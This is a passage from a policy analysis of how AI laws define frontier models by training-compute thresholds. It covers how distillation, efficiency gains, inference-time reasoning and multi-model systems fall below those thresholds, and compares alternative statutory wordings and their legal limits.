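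These projections are hard to check because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) still had to rely on Epoch AI's 2025 counts. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch was Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, which would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. Either growth slowed or companies did not disclose their largest runs.

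There is little sign yet that the American threshold covers too many models, but the EU's lower threshold already covers some fairly weak ones, such as the original GPT-4 of 2023, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

### Strong models below the thresholds

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table shows the scores and estimated training compute of six models, both from Epoch AI.

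| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 | No | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 | No | No |

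DeepSeek-R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within three points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute.

GPT-5 is the most awkward case for the American laws. It came out a month after Grok 4 and outscored it with much less computing, and by Epoch's estimate it would not count as a frontier model in California. Epoch calls that estimate speculative, and OpenAI may have used more computing than it suggests. But a threshold meant for the most advanced models should leave no doubt about whether it covers OpenAI's flagship.

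These scores are now old. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released with downloadable weights in July 2026, is now a better test of the thresholds. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked the model third for peak performance, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says the model uses 104.2 billion parameters at a time but gives no figure for its training data. The usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token shows how much text Moonshot would have needed to reach each threshold:

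- 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.042 × 10^11) ≈ 16 trillion tokens
- 10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.042 × 10^11) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained that model on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that its successor was trained on about 15 trillion more. If K3 was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took roughly 1.9 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold, but to reach the American laws' threshold of 10^26, later training would have had to use more than four times as much computing as pretraining. K3, one of the strongest models available in July 2026, was therefore very probably below the American threshold.

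### Better training methods

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) puts the improvement at about tenfold a year once training after pretraining is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

If the computing needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log10(g) years. The table starts from an ability that took 10^26 operations at the end of 2024.

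| Yearly factor | Time until it takes 10^25 | Operations needed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 1 year | 10^24 |
| 50 | 7 months | 4 × 10^22 |

Ho's best guess is that a developer could reach that ability at the end of 2026 with a hundredth of the original computing power. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a model with the same ability would already need only a quarter of the computing power set by the American threshold.

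Estimates of yearly efficiency gains are shaky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about 10 times a year by one method, but individual results ran from 2 to 400, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Moonshot AI, which can measure its own training, reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier.

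At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later models match an existing one with less computing. A reader objects in a comment on the article that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, whose developers used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods. This is a good objection to using 60× as a measure of scientific progress, but it matters less for a compute threshold. A threshold covers inefficient models as well as efficient ones, and later developers can easily match the inefficient ones while staying below it.

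It is also unclear what the yearly factor measures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, its advantage over an older design grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as the researchers used 30 times more computing. If that pattern holds for large models, efficiency would improve more slowly if computing budgets stopped growing. However, the researchers had to extrapolate a long way, from runs of at most 10^18 operations to 10^23.

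Another gap is that California's threshold counts the computing used to train a model, but apparently not the computing used in experiments to learn how to train it efficiently. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of research computing at each of the three companies it studied.

### Distillation and the 2026 dispute

Distillation saves computing because the smaller model learns from answers that a stronger one has already produced. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, not counting its original training. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold.

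DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1. The version with 1.5 billion scored only 34%. So distillation works less well for smaller models, and a distilled model may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, though probably not ten, and by much more for a narrow skill.

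Early in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, far more than the 4 billion above. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher he cites, thinks this amount of data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But Lambert points out that developers usually need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasons well in many settings. Distillation therefore probably explains only part of the Chinese models' efficiency.

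The alleged copying would matter to a compute threshold even if the companies had paid for every answer with Anthropic's permission, because the student models' compute totals leave out the computing that Anthropic used to train the teacher model.

### Computing after pretraining

California and the EU both count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, but an extra operation of it can improve a model much more than an extra operation of pretraining. Ho cites a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-5, giving a smaller model more training after pretraining. As the mix of the two changes, total compute becomes a poorer guide to a model's ability.

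Even counting a model's training compute can be difficult, as with Kimi K3. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, then distilled them into one. If the compute total used to apply a legal threshold to K3 left out the specialists' training, it would miss much of what made the model good.

Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. A 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and one with a million tokens of reasoning takes a thousand times as many, but the total compute used to train the model stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing compute rules and found that none imposes an obligation based on computing done while a model is answering.

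The same applies when many copies of a model work as a team. Kimi K2.5, for instance, can direct specialised agents that work in parallel, and running a hundred agents instead of one adds nothing to the training total. Sexton argues that rules for models do not cover the systems built around them, such as OpenAI's Codex, which gives a model the tools to write and run software. The developer of a covered model still has duties for the model inside such a system. If the model is below the threshold, though, nobody has those duties, however many copies run together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity for such work had risen 4.6-fold in a year.

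### Has anyone stayed below a threshold on purpose?

No developer is publicly known to have limited a model's training to escape an AI law. The known reasons for using less compute are commercial or practical.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Another hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, and the company needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Reasoning training offered similar improvements with much less compute. He did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

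Chinese developers have had fewer chips, partly because of American export controls. Those controls have probably encouraged the efficient models that American AI laws now fail to cover.

Estimates of their training compute don't suggest evasion either. When Nvidia wanted to sell as powerful a chip as the rules allowed, it designed the H20 to fall 1.3% below a limit. By contrast, Epoch's estimates for the main DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models of 2025 are mostly between a third and a half of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and far below the American one. DeepSeek released R1 more than six months before the EU's rules on models took effect, and Moonshot seems to have exceeded the EU threshold with K3.

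As far as anyone can tell, this is drift, but outsiders would have trouble detecting evasion. When Epoch has to infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it could easily mistake a model just below a threshold for one well above it. Regulators depend on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on reported figures under the EU's Act or Biden's order, or on whether developers had avoided the thresholds by distillation or by splitting up training. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom *Beyond Training* cites, list four ways a company could stay below a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and using more computing power to produce answers.

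### Is compute still a useful first filter?

The main case for thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), in which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which models are dangerous. They considered compute suitable because it correlates with ability and developers can estimate it before training. Sara Hooker responded to the general enthusiasm for such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, and recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

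Later work has mostly kept the idea of a filter while accepting much of Hooker's criticism. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure. *Beyond Training* still considers them useful for screening models during training but not for governing what happens afterwards. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) argues that thresholds cover some models they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. It recommends that a federal body maintain a definition based on dangerous abilities.

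Flagging a harmless model is a less serious error for a filter than missing a dangerous one. The harmless model's developer has some extra paperwork, and a regulator can exempt the model after a closer look, but nobody takes a closer look at a model the filter misses. The evidence since 2024 therefore counts more against the American threshold, which has no fallback for models below it, than against the EU's, which is ten times lower and comes with a power to designate models individually.

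Defenders of thresholds can reasonably reply that new abilities tend to appear first in expensive models, so a rule that covers those models gives society some warning before cheaper ones catch up. But the warning is short. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The warning also depends on the leading models being above the threshold. If Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is right, the leading model of August 2025 was not above 10^26.

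*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls pretraining compute "a good example of how a proxy can go wrong". It would instead define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose benchmark performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking when they appeared, and it would drop older models such as GPT-4 without anyone amending a threshold. But a developer cannot measure a model's performance before training it. The paper also concedes that a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one area but score poorly on general benchmarks.

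## Which wording would cover the successors of today's AI models?

Drafters who want an AI law to last have five main kinds of wording to choose from, and each has a real example.

- *A fixed number.* California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only the Legislature can change the figure.
- *A number that officials may change.* The FRONTIER Act starts from the same figure but lets a Commerce Department official raise it. A more flexible version would let the official lower it too.
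- *A number or equivalent performance.* An early text of California's SB 1047 added models expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The cases below use a simpler version, which covers any model that does perform that well on standard benchmarks.
- *Designation by capability.* The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, tells the Commerce Department to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, and to designate the models that meet them. Their developers would have to report dangerous incidents within seven days.
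- *The developer's spending.* Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, though they offer the figure only as an illustration.

Four imaginary successors to today's models show where each kind of wording fails.

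### A distilled model

Suppose a company trains a small model on a leading model's answers, using 5 × 10^24 operations, and the result outperforms every model of 2024.

The fixed threshold is 20 times too high to cover this model. An official who can only raise the threshold could not bring the model under the rule. One who can also lower it would have to cut it to a twentieth of its current value, which would also bring in every other model above the new threshold, including the original GPT-4 of 2023.

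The equivalence clause covers the model directly. It may be too broad, since distilled models can do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Designation could also cover the model, because the Commerce Department need not consider how the developer made it. But Moran's bill does not require developers to notify the department about models it has not yet designated, so officials might have to find this one themselves.

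Under the spending test, whether the law covers a successor model depends on who made it. The law already applies to OpenAI, but it would not apply to a startup that made the model with $50 million.

### A model that improves by working longer

The second model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. It is mediocre when it answers immediately, but it matches the leading models when it can work on a problem for an hour.

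In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, although it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. They cite an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who likened the gain from reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

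The fixed number doesn't cover the model, because the computing it does while answering is not training. Lowering the number would cover it, but a model's training figure is the same whether it gets a second or an hour to answer. Whether the equivalence clause covers the model depends on how long the testers let it work. A drafter could fix this by requiring tests with as much computing power as the developer offers its customers. Officials who designate models could set the same condition and revise it later.

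The spending test covers the model if its developer is large. It would not cover a company that downloads someone else's model and spends $2 billion running it on hard problems, because the sample text counts only spending on developing or training models.

### A system of many small models

The third developer trains 100 specialist models separately, with 2 × 10^24 operations each, and links them into a system that performs as well as the best single model. The total is 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the American threshold, but each specialist reaches only 2% of that threshold. The laws count operations model by model. A regulator could argue that the linked system is one model, but the statutes do not define where one model ends and another begins.

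The equivalence clause has the same weakness if it mentions only models, since no specialist model would score well alone. Moran's bill is somewhat better because it defines "artificial intelligence" to include complete systems such as software agents and robots. But it leaves "model" undefined, so a company could contest the designation of a group of models.

The spending test suits this case best because nobody has to count models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require a covered company to regularly disclose any major new capability in any of its models or systems. They also describe a danger that rules for single models would miss. A company might own a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Neither is very worrying alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge.

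### A system not trained on a broad data set

The last successor is a hypothetical general-purpose agent that learns by trial and error in simulated worlds instead of from text, using 10^27 operations. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself without studying human games.

This is ten times the American threshold, but the law may still not cover the agent. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives received it in July 2026, sets three conditions for a foundation model. The first is that its developer "trained [it] on a broad data set". California's definition is almost the same. The government could argue that records of millions of varied trials are a broad data set, and a court might agree. If it didn't, officials who can change only the threshold could not extend the law to the agent.

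SB 1047 had no condition about data, so an equivalence clause modelled on it could cover the agent. However, the usual benchmarks consist largely of written questions, and a system that never learned to read would fail them even if it operated machinery well. Designation avoids this problem. Moran's bill has no condition about training data, and its definition of AI includes any artificial system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight.

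The sample text for the spending test repeats the flaw in the current laws. It counts only work on models trained on "extensive, diverse datasets", and describes these models as "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures". A company devoted entirely to the new method could argue that none of its spending counts, though a company that also spent $1 billion on ordinary models would still be covered. "Comparable" is a similarity clause that does not name the property to compare, although "particularly" suggests that neural networks are only an example.

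| Wording | Distilled model | Model that works longer | Many small models | No broad data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, 10^26 | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Number officials may only raise | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Number officials may raise or lower | If cut below 5 × 10^24 | If cut below 3 × 10^25 | If cut below 2 × 10^24 | Doubtful |
| Number or equivalent performance | Yes | Depends on time allowed in tests | Only if it mentions systems | Only if benchmarks suit it |
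| Designation by capability | Yes, once officials find it | Yes, once officials find it | Probably | Yes, once officials find it |
| Developer's spending over $1 billion | If the developer is large | If the developer is large | If the developer is large | Doubtful for a company using only the new method |

A drafter could easily close some of these gaps by deleting the condition about data and writing "model or system, including models that work together". Adding the phrase Congress used for aircraft in 1945, "now known or hereafter invented", would make it hard to argue that a new training method lies outside the law. But a better definition of a model does not help much if the law applies only to models above a fixed numerical threshold.

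### The case for a simple number

Defenders of compute thresholds care more about having a rule that works now than about covering distant successors. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* calls training compute relatively easy to define, measure and verify. It adds that the models using the most compute cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

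Caputo (2025) describes another advantage. While progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs, regulators could see which companies were buying the necessary resources and roughly predict what the next model could do, so governments had time to prepare. But Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending, which would remove much of the benefit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute that compute is easy to measure. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computing it does for customers might count as training. A covered model might also discover a better design, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the successor is covered too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators can answer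 such questions, but expect different states to answer them differently, so that one state would regulate a model that another would not.

These complications matter most for models close to the threshold. The distilled model is 20 times below it, so no method of counting its own training would change the result.

David Sacks objects that low thresholds cover too much. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports remarks he made on 30 November 2026 about the threshold of 10^25 operations in Anthropic's draft bill. He put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

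He is right that fixed costs burden small firms more. But the FRONTIER Act's spending test for the heavier duties protects startups more precisely than a threshold of 10^27, which would almost certainly exclude even Kimi K3.

### Who should update the definition?

Two think tanks want experts to maintain a definition based on what models can do. Sexton, writing for Third Way, accepts compute as a workable proxy but wants definitions that are "dynamic and, ideally, capability-based". He would give the power to the federal government because models cross state borders, and would have the states align their rules until Congress acts. The Center for Data Innovation is more worried about regulating too much and calls unnecessary coverage a "compliance tax". It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, to write the definition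 in consultation with industry and update it regularly.

Both proposals depend on officials acting quickly, which American procedure makes difficult. An agency normally has to publish a proposed change, take comments, answer them and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months.

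Suppose the whole process takes a year and the change takes effect 180 days later, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, Epoch AI's uncertain central estimate, it will have fallen about 32-fold by the time the new number applies. Even at twofold a year, it will have fallen almost threefold.

Moran's bill could be similarly slow because it requires the Commerce Department to designate models by regulation. If one regulation can designate every model above a certain level of ability, it would cover new models as they appear. If each model needs its own regulation, many will be out of date before the department designates them.

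Congress can shorten the process by setting deadlines or letting an agency skip the comment period. Agencies can sometimes waive steps themselves, as BIS did with the waiting period for its October 2023 chip rule. But commenters often catch mistakes, and an agency that skips the comment period has less evidence that affected companies can operate under the rule.

### How much can Congress leave to officials?

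Three American legal doctrines limit broad wording, and *Legal Considerations* explains how each might affect a definition of frontier AI.

The first comes from *Loper Bright*, the decision that ended deference to agencies, and arises when Congress only implies that an agency may define a term. Suppose a statute copied SB 1047's equivalence clause but did not say who should translate it into a number each year. If an agency announced that 3 × 10^24 operations today were equivalent to 10^26 in 2024, a developer could sue, and the court would follow the agency only as far as it found the agency's reasoning persuasive. Some agencies would set a cautious number to avoid the lawsuit.

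Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, when it rejected a rule on power plant emissions. *Legal Considerations* imagines a licensing law that lets BIS define frontier models by "technical conditions". BIS uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then a new kind of AI reaches the highest level of ability with little compute, and BIS adds a capability test. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had never clearly approved so large an extension, even though the drafters had given BIS the power to update the definition for just such a case.

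The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to hand over its legislative power. It is currently a weak limit, because a statute needs only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both in 1935. Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in 2019, in which Congress would make the policy decisions and leave the details to agencies. The Court declined to tighten the rule in June 2025, when it upheld a federal fund that subsidises telephone and internet service.

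Drafters therefore have to avoid both a narrow power to adjust a number, which will not let officials respond when compute stops mattering, and a vague power to regulate dangerous AI, which is open to legal challenge. Justice Elena Kagan objected in *West Virginia* that Congress uses broad words because it cannot foresee what an agency will face. This is a strong criticism of the major questions doctrine, but drafters still have to work within it.

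The safest course is probably to grant the broad power explicitly and state its purpose. Moran's bill comes close. It expressly requires the department to set the thresholds, lists the risks they should address, and directs officials to give particular weight to specific dangers, such as models that evade human control or help people build weapons. The duties it imposes are also fairly light, and courts accept more discretion when an agency has less power over the people it regulates. The MONITOR Act's power to approve releases would need more exact guidance. A statute could also expressly let officials replace training compute with another measure.

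These doctrines govern Congress and federal agencies. State courts apply their own rules to powers that a state legislature delegates.

### Ability is visible only after training

A power to designate models by capability, however well it is drafted, comes too late for risks that arise before officials can test the finished model. For example, thieves might steal a half-trained model, or a company might use a finished one internally before anyone outside has examined it.

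The EU deals with this by having developers estimate compute before training. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a model under the law, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Moran's bill partly addresses this by barring governments, with some exceptions, from using a developer's incident reports to regulate or prosecute it. That makes reporting a problem less risky, but a developer that wants to avoid designation could still do less testing.

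The spending test avoids both difficulties. The sample text covers a company that plans to spend $1 billion in the current year, so its duties can begin before training does, and the law applies regardless of what the company later discovers about a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law mostly regulates medicines one by one because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but it regulates many financial firms as whole companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the list of leading AI companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to revise a spending test less often.

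A company might try to escape the rule by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. The authors reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that a split would be obvious. A statute can treat them as one by adding the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates to its own, as the FRONTIER Act does.

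Their answer to the startup with the distilled model is weaker. They accept that a spending test will not be enough if dangerous abilities become cheap, and they admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, and they worry that strict controls on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty. Their main reply is that the largest developers will still create distinctive risks that need their own rules. This is a convincing reason to have a spending test, but not to rely on it alone.

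Designation covers much of what the spending test misses. A statute could put standing duties on every company that spends more than $1 billion and let officials designate a smaller developer's model that they find dangerous. Startups would have no duties unless officials contacted them, which would meet most of Sacks's objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a milder hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. Under it, a developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations takes on duties for all its activities. California deleted a similar provision from SB 53.

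### Draft international agreements

Two published drafts for international agreements show how private researchers would handle new methods between countries. No government has adopted either.

In 2023, AI policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty based on a global cap on the compute used to develop an AI system. The cap has the same strengths and weaknesses as any other fixed numerical limit.

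The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published a more elaborate draft agreement in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and would cap training at 10^24 operations, low enough to prohibit the distilled model described above and each of the 100 specialists. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research on more efficient training does both, so the draft would forbid the work that makes a compute cap obsolete instead of trying to describe the results in advance.

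The research ban is a purpose clause, and it would be much harder to enforce than the cap. Inspectors can count chips, but a few people with a modest number of computers can develop a better algorithm. The ban would also cover much of ordinary computer science, since most work on making AI cheaper also makes it more capable. MIRI's researchers concede that new methods could still weaken the agreement, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.
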